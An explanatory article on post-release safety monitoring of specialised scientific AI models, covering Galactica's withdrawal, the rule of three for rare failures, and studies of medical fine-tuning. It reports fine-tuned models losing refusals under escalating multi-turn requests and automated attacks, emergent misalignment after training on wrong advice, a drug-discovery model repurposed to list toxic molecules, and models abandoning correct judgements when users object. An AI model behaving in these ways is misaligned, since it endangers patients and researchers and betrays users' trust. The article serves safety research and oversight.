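# Monitoring specialised scientific AI models for safety failures after release

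## What specialised scientific models are and why some failures appear only in use

A specialised scientific model is an AI model that its developer has fine-tuned or purpose-built for a field such as biology, chemistry or medicine. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller body of data. Developers test these models before release, but some dangerous behaviour appears only when scientists use them. Three kinds of monitoring can detect it. Incident reporting collects structured accounts of harm and near misses from users, developers and others. Usage auditing examines records of how people use a model, through automated classifiers or human review. Periodic re-evaluation tests a released model again, on a schedule or when something relevant changes.

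An early case is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) describe training it on 106 billion tokens (fragments of words, formulas and code), most of them from 48 million scientific papers. The training data also included protein sequences and chemical formulas. On standard benchmarks for stereotypes and toxic language, the model mostly did better than the general models they compared it with. The largest version scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that measure whether a model gives true answers. The two other models in that comparison scored 21% and 19%, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that 26% was still low.

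Meta launched Galactica on 15 November, according to a Technology Review story excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. It took the public demo down on 17 November after an outcry over text that sounded plausible but was factually wrong and in some cases highly offensive, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). In the notice reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and gave no reason for the withdrawal. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat a year later that Meta had not wanted to mislead people into using the model. She added that Meta had released it without a guide to responsible use, and that people had treated a research project as a product that would write their papers. *Galactica's dis-assemblage*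 (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to hallucination (a model's invention of false statements) and weak performance.

Monitoring wasn't needed to discover that Galactica made things up. The paper included the 26% figure, and the model card, Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, warns that the model is "often prone to hallucination", especially on less cited topics. The benchmarks could not show what would happen when the public asked for whole encyclopedia articles on subjects they chose. Only the demo was withdrawn. As The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out that month, anyone could still use the model, and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) remain available to download.

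### Kinds of model and forms of release

Galactica is somewhat hard to classify because it is a language model that was also trained on data about molecules and proteins. Other specialised models fit more neatly into one of three kinds.

A developer can make a specialised scientific model by training a general language model further on a science. The resulting model still answers in prose, plans experiments and writes code. It also inherits the base model's refusals, though fine-tuning can weaken them. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind appears to be one such model. It combines the coding and tool use of the general model GPT-5.5 with stronger abilities in chemistry and genomics.

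Other models learn directly from biological or chemical data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several. ESM3, a protein model, designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Evo 2, a genome model, learned from about nine trillion base pairs of DNA and can generate sequences around a million bases long. Such a model typically outputs a string of letters that stand for amino acids or bases, and a reader cannot tell by eye whether the string is dangerous. The model may also have no refusal behaviour to lose. Evo 2's developers relied instead on leaving viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, and Chan and colleagues argue that the alignment techniques used on general models transfer poorly to biological ones.

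The last kind is a model inside a regulated product, such as hospital software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan. The doctor may not know which model the software uses, but the manufacturer already has legal duties to monitor the product after sale, which makers of protein models generally do not have.

How a developer releases a model matters as much for monitoring as what kind of model it is, because the release determines who can observe the model in use. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can record every question and answer, unless it has promised a customer not to keep them. It can also limit access to vetted organisations, an arrangement known as trusted access, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind. Some customers run the model on their own machines, which a drug company may insist on to protect unpublished compounds. These customers hold the records themselves,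 and the developer learns only what they choose to share. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no central record of its use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of open models may be poorly placed to track their impact. Meta released Galactica both as a hosted demo and as open weights, so it could switch off the demo but not the copies people had downloaded.

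### What counts as a safety failure

A safety failure is model behaviour that causes or could cause harm. One kind is a dangerous error, such as telling a chemist that two reagents are safe to store together when they are not. Another is the loss of a refusal, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent when the base model would have declined.

Misuse requires neither of these, because the model may work exactly as its developer intended for a person who intends harm. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery and reversed its objective so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known agents. The same review distinguishes biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate harm, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. The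 distinction matters for monitoring because a scientist harmed by a wrong answer has some reason to report it, while someone who got the help they wanted in causing harm has none.

Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It can degrade performance even though the model itself has not changed since it passed its tests. The inputs change, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different from those in the training data. The correct answers change when a virus evolves until an antibody no longer neutralises it. A model that predicts which antibodies work will still predict that this one does.

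Developers can try to list such failures in advance, starting with the intended use and then considering foreseeable misuse. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for this immature, because what a general-purpose system can do depends on context, prompting and the tools it is used with. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

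### Why tests before release miss rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model can pass its tests and fail in use. People may ask it things that differ from the test questions, as they did with Galactica. Or they may ask the same kinds of questions, but far more of them. A typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while the most widely used language models answer billions a day.

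The second reason is that tests can miss rare failures by chance, even at scales much smaller than billions of uses. Suppose a chemistry model gives a dangerous answer at random once in every 10,000 uses. Each test then has a 0.9999 chance of producing no dangerous answer, so a developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%, chance of seeing none at all.

What may the developer conclude from it? Call the true failure rate p. The chance of a clean run of n tests is (1 − p)^n. Now ask how high p could be before a clean run became a real surprise, say an outcome with only a 5% chance:

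(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The true rate in the example, 1 in 10,000, is well below this bound, so the developer who reports it is correct.

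Once the model is released and used 50,000 times a week, the failure that testing never showed occurs about five times a week, and the chance of a week without one is less than 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release, the developer would have needed about 30,000 tests. That is little work if a program can grade the answers, but a great deal if a chemist has to read each one.

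No practical number of tests is enough to catch rarer failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a prompt that comes up once in a hundred million and leads a chat model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably not include it, but it would come up about a hundred times in ten billion prompts in use.

One way around this is to collect more information from each test question. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability p that the model fails on any one attempt at a question, which is often tiny but not zero, rather than only recording whether it failed. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ tends to follow a straight line, aψ + b. Extending that line to a share of 1 in n gives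 −(log n + b)/a, roughly the score to expect from the worst of n questions. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases.

That is a good result for a hundredfold leap, but the line can describe only the kinds of question in the test set. If real use includes a rare and riskier kind that the test set lacks, the forecast will be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the worst case for all eleven language models they tested. They propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error 14-fold to 60-fold in two small artificial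 settings. It is not known whether this would help a model for chemists. Research regularly produces compounds and sequences that no test set has contained, so laboratory use may often include the kinds of question that make the forecast too low.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug regulators have used the same arithmetic for decades. An international guideline, published in the United States as the FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. Under it, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, and they do not expect trials to characterise adverse events that occur in fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. (An adverse event is a harmful event that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.) The guideline also calls for 100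 patients to be treated for a year. If none of them has a serious adverse event, regulators can conclude that the yearly rate is no more than 3%, which is the rule of three with n = 100.

Actual trials are often no bigger. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues counted the people studied for 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 (*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, 2026). The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared in trials of those sizes could still affect about 1 patient in 600 for ordinary medicines, or 1 in 110 for orphan medicines.

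Even a large trial can leave an upper bound on risk that is too loose to be useful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a hypothetical drug suspected of causing liver failure, with 6,000 patients followed for six months and no cases. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper bound is 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If the background rate of liver failure is 1 case per 100,000 person-years, the trial has ruled out only rates more than a hundred times the background rate. A clean test record for a chemistry model has the same weakness wherever the tolerable failure rate is very low, as it surely is for help with a nerve agent.

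Tests of medicines can also mislead because drugs are used under different conditions after launch. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on planning safety monitoring notes that, soon after launch, a much larger population may take a drug in a short time, in settings unlike those of the trials. The study of a drug's safety therefore continues after approval. Of the 498 medicines that Bouwman and colleagues counted, 410 came to market with plans for additional safety monitoring.

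In some respects a model is easier to monitor than a drug. A developer that hosts its model can record every use, while a drug company hears about only a small and uneven share of what happens to patients. The developer can also rerun a suspect question many times, but a drug company can't repeat a patient's treatment in the same way.

A drug keeps the active substance that was tested in its trials, so ten years of reports add up to evidence about one thing. A model's version, tools and users all change, sometimes within months. OpenAI, for example, has updated GPT-Rosalind, added software plugins for it to work through and widened access to eligible organisations worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that the software around a model can make it more capable than the bare model and can bring out help that the base model would have withheld. A bound of 3/n therefore applies only to the version,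 tools and sort of user in the tests, and after an update the developer has to argue that the old tests still apply or run them again. Two user reports of harm from one model, made six months apart, may also concern different systems under the same name, and readers can't tell whether they do unless each report records the version.

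## How specialised models fail and what traces the failures leave

Fine-tuning changes a model more than most updates do, so a developer can't assume that the base model's safety results still hold for the specialised version. In medicine, where most of the evidence comes from, training on harmless data has weakened some models' refusals, left others about the same and strengthened a few. Other failures don't involve refusals, and some leave no trace that a developer would notice.

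### Refusals after medical training

One of the clearest drops in safety appears in *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics. The researchers had language models write requests that violate 67 guidelines of the Japan Medical Association, then spread each request over a conversation that starts innocently and gradually becomes harmful. They put 2,345 of these three-turn conversations to 22 models, and two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

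Liu and colleagues tested two of the medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, alongside the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the medical training. The base model with 8 billion parameters scored 5.60 and its medical version scored 4.50. At 32 billion parameters the drop was larger, from 6.40 to 4.85, so the large medical model scored lower than the small general one.

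Several medical models scored below 4.0 by the third turn. Across all 22 models, the median fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Part of that fall is due to the test's design, since the opening request is usually harmless, but a model that gives in when a user persists could still pass a test made of single questions. The comparison with base models covers only two pairs from one developer, and both base models already scored well below 10.

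*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models by giving each one control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and issuing 270 harmful instructions. One told the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, and another told it to give a patient medication labelled for someone else. The models could refuse or reply with a plan of action. GPT-5.4 judged that, on average, 54.4% of replies violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

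In a comparison of 14 medical models with their general counterparts, the violation rate was lower after medical training in only seven pairs. The mean change was a fall of 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its base model at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. A hospital or laboratory therefore can't tell from the word "medical" whether a model is safer or less safe than its base model.

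Fine-tuning weakened refusals only modestly in very small models. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on healthcare, law or finance, then gave each 200 harmful requests. Among the models that had safety training, the share of requests they failed to refuse rose by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training. One model's safety at first seemed to collapse because the scoring program missed refusals spelled with a curly apostrophe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that such results also depend on the choice of benchmark and judge.

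In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) report weakened safety in specialised models for code and mathematics, but not in the medical model they tested, a version of MedGemma. Medicine may therefore not be the field where specialisation weakens safety most.

### An audit of public fine-tunes

Laboratories can also download fine-tuned models that strangers have published. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited a selection from Hugging Face, a public repository of open-weight models. They started from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, filtered them by documentation and picked a varied set by hand. They then used 15 benchmarks to compare twelve models with the safety-trained versions of two base models. The table gives the mean change in points, and a minus sign means the model did worse than the base model.

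| Base model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting requests for help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

One of the eight Llama entries is actually the raw model from before safety training, which naturally refuses less. Without it, the mean loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks falls from 4.8 to 0.6. The other seven vary widely. On harmful requests, one lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2.

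Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe models among the twelve, and none is a scientific model, so the audit doesn't show how often scientific fine-tunes lose their refusals. It does give a reason to test a downloaded model before using it, because some models had changed little and others had lost many of their refusals, whether or not their pages carried safety notes.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

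A model's parameters can be pictured as a point, θ, in a space with billions of dimensions, and training moves the point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked where it goes. They compared a model with a deliberately unsafe copy to find a direction of danger, V, with length 1. Then they fine-tuned the original on harmless data and calculated, at each step t, how much of the movement lay along V:

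movement towards danger = (θ_t − θ_0) · V

In one run, Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Its movement towards danger grew from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. This fits an earlier idea that a safety-trained model sits in a basin, where it stays safe under small changes but quickly becomes unsafe once changes go past a certain point. If so, a developer who keeps fine-tuning one model on new data could see several good test results in a row just before the model's safety collapses.

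Another explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so fine-tuning that changes how replies begin can easily stop the model from refusing. Both explanations can be true.

A specialised model may keep a weakened ability to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and drives refusal. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took this direction from Llama-2 and strengthened it in a medical version of the same model. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. Before the repair, the medical model had refused all 100 plain harmful requests it was given, so testing it only with such requests would not have revealed the weakness.

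UltraMedical and the larger MedGemma are evidence that medical training need not make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Deliberate attempts to preserve refusals during training have been less successful. Paramkusham tried three methods, and none made the safety-trained models refuse more harmful requests. Mixing examples of safe answers into the training data raised the share of harmful requests that got through by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The work on parameter movement offers another option, since it gives each training example a risk score that a developer could use to leave out the riskiest ones.

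### When the medical data are wrong

The models discussed so far were trained on sound data. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health and science, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions, many of them far from the field of training.

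Models trained on wrong answers in one field became malicious or unethical well outside it. One trained on bad car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Models trained on the correct answers did not show it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. This is a concern because a careless medical dataset is likely to contain subtle errors.

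A real dataset, though, would rarely be entirely wrong. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect answers. With data written by people, it appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

The effect is also less general than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Most models learned the task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Misalignment was harder to prevent when models were trained on bad medical advice,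 perhaps because giving false medical answers is so close to being untruthful in general. Early stopping prevented the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of those cases.

Smaller models can also become misaligned, though not reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which medical data produced misalignment rates of about 42% in a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 0 to 9% in one with 8 billion. Mixing in ordinary data may reduce the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, showed negligible misalignment outside medicine, though models of that size might have shown little even without the ordinary chat.

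In a general assistant, this fault would probably alarm someone within days, but it might never show in a laboratory tool that people only ask about antibiotics.

### Confident errors

Medical training can also make a model's answers more overconfident. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, tested three medical and three general models on 200 real patients' questions. Three language models rated the answers for risky language on a scale from 0 to 5. The models' average risk scores were similar, ranging from 1.24 to 1.43. But BioMistral and OpenBioLLM scored 0.195 and 0.255 points higher for overconfident claims than the general models paired with them. When a patient asked about treatment for bacterial vaginosis, BioMistral made a flat statement about genital warts, which the patient had not mentioned. The third medical model, Med42, whose training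 used clinical instructions, showed no such increase.

These differences are small, and the judges agreed poorly on what counts as overconfident. Their agreement was 0.31 at best, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. OpenBioLLM also comes from a different family than the general model in its pair, so medical training may not explain the gap.

The risk score had almost no correlation (−0.065) with how many of the essential facts an answer left out or got wrong, so an audit that only checks facts will miss a good deal of risky advice. Gan and colleagues point out that specialised models can produce harmful answers with high confidence, so a safeguard can't rely on the model's own uncertainty either.

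Some errors appear only when the user disagrees. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested models on clinical cases in a clean version and a messier one. In 40 of the cases, the patient contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying any drinking when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver injury. Under contradiction, Qwen3-8B abandoned 27% of its correct judgements, and a medically fine-tuned version abandoned half of its own (14 of 28). The numbers are small, but a standard accuracy test would have given little warning, because the seven models in the study did not differ significantly on a clean task of ranking clinical priorities.

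A score can also improve because a model has got worse. The same team tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 4 bits per parameter, as a laboratory might do to run the model on its own machines. When contradicted, it reversed only 5% of its correct judgements, compared with 27% for GPT-5. It was also very poor at picking out relevant facts from a rambling account. Shen and colleagues conclude that it looked steady because it was hardly taking in the new information.

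### Unsafe laboratory advice

In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% said they regularly used language models to design experiments. Zhou, Yang and colleagues report the survey in *LabSafety Bench* (2024), where they also tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and 404 written scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none reached 70%. They averaged 70% on naming common hazards but 53% on spotting how someone might carry out a procedure wrongly.

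In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at listing hazards (67.85%), partly because it wrote longer lists. GPT-4o overtook it once the researchers fixed the number of hazards each model could name. They also found that fine-tuning on laboratory safety substantially improved smaller models, so specialised training can remove dangerous errors as well as introduce them.

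Newer models were still better at choosing a safe answer than at producing one. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) showed models camera views from a laboratory robot and asked them to identify dangers and plan safe actions. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on multiple choice and 53.7% on the open tasks, while people scored 92.0% and 87.3%. Both benchmarks mainly tested general models, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. The gap is still a good reason not to accept a multiple-choice result as proof that a model gives safe advice in the laboratory.

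Bad advice of this kind may lead to a spill, a fire or a near miss, which someone is likely to record. The record will mention a model only if someone thinks to ask whether one was used.

### Unfamiliar compounds and unmeasured hazards

A model can usually produce a prediction for an organism or compound unlike anything in its training data, and that prediction looks the same as its other predictions. Meta warned of the same weakness in Galactica, which was more likely to make things up about less cited topics. Evo 2 has this weakness by design. Its training data excludes human viruses, so a virologist should expect poor results on them.

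The trace of a model's failure is a failed experiment, and experiments fail for many reasons. Suppose 40% of a model's suggested compounds normally fail in the laboratory, but 60% fail in an unfamiliar chemical class. After ten experiments in that class, a chemist would expect about six failures instead of four, but six or more would occur about one time in six even at the normal 40% rate. After 50 experiments, the expected count is 30 instead of 20, and 30 or more would occur less than 1% of the time at the normal rate. A single laboratory could take months to run 50 such experiments, and it would notice the pattern only if it had recorded the model's version and the class of each compound.

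A hazardous capability that nobody measured at release may leave no trace. For example, researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. A test of how well the model designed medicines would not have measured that ability, and ordinary users would not have come across it. A developer learns of such a capability by testing for it, or after someone has misused it.

### What each failure leaves behind

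Of the failures described here, only confident invention has a clear record in actual use, from Galactica. The evidence on refusals, contradiction and laboratory safety comes from researchers testing models with prepared questions, and no patient or chemist acted on the answers. The times below are estimates based on how people would discover each failure.

| Failure | Trace it leaves | Time to appear | Evidence |
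|---|---|---|---|
| Lost refusal | Usually no complaint; a pattern in the logs, if anyone keeps them; a lower score on a test with persistent users | Days in the logs; otherwise the next re-evaluation | Tests |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Complaints; users rewording the same question | Hours to days | Tests |
| Misbehaviour outside the field after training on flawed data | Alarming replies; a lower score on questions from outside the field | Days in a general assistant; perhaps never in a narrow tool | Tests |
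| Confident false statement | A complaint, if the user checks; otherwise nothing | Hours after a public launch; months if the error enters a protocol | Use and tests |
| Correct judgement abandoned when the user disagrees | Logged answers that change after an objection; a lower score on a stress test | Weeks in the logs, or the next stress test | Tests |
| Unsafe laboratory advice | A near miss or accident, often with no mention of the model | Minutes to days for the accident; much longer to link it to the model | Tests |
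| Poor prediction for an unfamiliar organism or compound | Failed experiments | Weeks for one failure; months for a pattern | Mostly inference, with a developer's warning for Galactica |
| Hazardous capability not measured at release | Nothing, until someone tests for it or misuses it | Months to years | A research demonstration |

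## Collecting reports of harm, from drug safety to AI

A developer may never learn of a near miss in a laboratory, or a wrong answer that a careful user caught, unless somebody reports it. Drug regulators have relied on such reports for about sixty years, mainly through spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and others volunteer reports of harm they suspect a drug has caused.

Collecting reports of harm from drugs grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national systems in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization started an international monitoring programme. In the United States, a 1962 law required companies to report adverse drug reactions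 to the FDA, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a similar system for AI.

### From a doctor's suspicion to a national database

If a patient's skin begins to blister and peel two weeks after she starts a new epilepsy drug, her doctor can report a suspected reaction without proof that the drug caused it. Under the current international standard, published in the United States as the FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), a report needs only four things: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect drug and at least one adverse event. The drug company should try to obtain any that are missing, because the case can't go to a regulator without all four.

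The doctor doesn't have to state that the drug caused the blisters either, because regulators treat a spontaneous report as a suspicion that the drug caused the event. They are also interested in some events that harmed nobody, such as a medication error that staff caught before it reached the patient, or a drug that had no effect.

How quickly a report must reach the regulator depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, endangers her life, puts her in hospital or leaves her with a lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't mention it, or mentions only a milder form. Rules differ between countries, but reports that qualify for fast handling must reach the regulator within 15 calendar days.

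Reports of the same harm need to use the same term before they can be counted together. One doctor may write "Lyell's syndrome" and another "toxic epidermal necrolysis" for the same severe skin reaction. Coders translate both into a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary that regulators and companies share. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, point out that hospitals have no such common vocabulary for AI systems, so several hospitals could encounter the same fault and describe it so differently that nobody connects their reports.

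Duplicates are another problem. The doctor, a hospital pharmacist and the patient's daughter may all report the same case, and the company may pass on a fourth report. Staff look for reports that agree on the patient, the drug and the dates, then merge them. Duplicates can greatly inflate a count. For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gathered safety notices about AI medical devices from regulators' websites in 18 European countries. Removing duplicates cut the number of relevant notices from 686 to 179.

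Someone may also go back to the doctor to ask whether the skin healed after the patient stopped taking the drug, and what else she was taking. The finished report then goes into a national database. Until recently, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. In March 2026 it opened a single platform, which publishes reports as they come in instead of every quarter, and it planned to add medical devices by the end of May.

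### How much goes unreported

Most adverse drug reactions never enter this system. Hazell and Shakir (*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for reactions intensively and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

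Even serious reactions mostly went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was also 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often fatal. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions, so the disease doesn't determine the reporting rate.

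Because the rate of under-reporting varies so much, nobody can calculate the number of events from the number of reports. Suppose a regulator holds 30 reports of a reaction. If 94% of cases go unreported, there were about 500 cases. The total would be about 170 if 82% went unreported, and 1,500 if 98% did.

Spontaneous reporting can still reveal that a problem exists. If each case has a 6% chance of being reported, the chance of receiving no reports after 50 cases is 0.94^50, or about 5%. Among a million users of a drug, even a rare reaction will soon occur 50 times. A protein model used by 200 laboratories may never produce 50 similar failures, so a reporting rate that drug regulators can tolerate could leave the model's developer with no reports.

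### Proposals for AI

In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the name algorithmovigilance for the monitoring of algorithms in health care. He modelled it on pharmacovigilance, the study and prevention of harm from drugs already in use. Balendran and colleagues developed the idea into five practices:

- Developers keep evaluating a system after approval, at other hospitals and at later dates, much as drug companies file periodic safety reports.
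- Anyone who comes into contact with the system can report a harmful event, including patients.
- Hospitals and developers describe data, models and errors in standard terms.
- Investigators work out whether the system caused the harm. A doctor may stop a drug to see whether the symptom goes away, and a developer can rerun the case or remove parts of the system one at a time.
- Users learn what has gone wrong so far. European drug information sorts side effects into bands, from very common (at least 1 patient in 10) to very rare (fewer than 1 in 10,000), and an AI system could come with a similar list.

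These arguments rely on an analogy, and Balendran and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Whether an AI system works in a new place depends on the surrounding software and how staff work, as well as on the patients. The reports may also contain private medical records. Later writers have kept the name and widened its scope. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint, includes complaints and users' behaviour, and recommends a monitoring plan, written before launch, that names the people responsible.

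Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compared the design of 11 systems. They argue that anyone who sets up a reporting system for AI has to specify which events count, what a report contains, who reports and by when, who sees the information, and what penalties or protections apply.

Gailmard and colleagues answer the first of these with a two-tier scheme. Reporting would be compulsory only for a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and voluntary for lesser harms. The main AI developers, who know most about how their systems behave, would have to report, while users and companies that build on the models could choose to. They warn that a broad duty would bury important reports under trivial ones. The list could grow once the agency in charge had learned to handle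 the reports.

In the California report on frontier AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend adverse event reporting and say that regulators could act on many of the reports under powers they already have. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho contributed to the California report, so it isn't an independent endorsement.

The two-tier scheme fits some failures of scientific models well. A laboratory explosion after bad advice would clearly belong on the compulsory list, and an invented reference would not. The scheme fits less well when nobody can judge severity at the time. A wrong prediction about a compound may waste an afternoon, or it may put the compound into an animal study. The main developer may also be the wrong party to hold responsible for reporting. If a university group fine-tunes an open-weight model and a drug company runs the result on its own machines,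 the base model's developer will not know about the failure, and the university group may have no staff to receive reports. Gailmard and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that a duty to report works only if people can recognise a reportable event, and suggest adjusting the duty to an organisation's size, skill and access to the model's outputs.

### What happened with medical devices

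Reporting is already compulsory for AI in medical devices, which is the closest thing to a real trial of these proposals. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the American rules and examines the resulting reports.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Importers and the hospitals that use the devices have their own reporting duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The usual deadline is 30 days, or 5 days when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The rules cover user errors as well as device faults.

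Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices for the years 2010 to 2023. An instrument that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a home blood-glucose monitor for 275. The team states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI, but in their own table the four types of product with the most reports add up to only 776, or 82%. On either figure, most of the devices had few reports or none. The devices with the most reports aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because, as Babic and colleagues point out, their manufacturers may have been more conscientious about reporting.

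All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, as did 90% of reports on medical devices in general. The date was missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers had tried to fill some of these gaps and failed. The maker of the glucose monitor noted in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot, and in another that the user had never replied.

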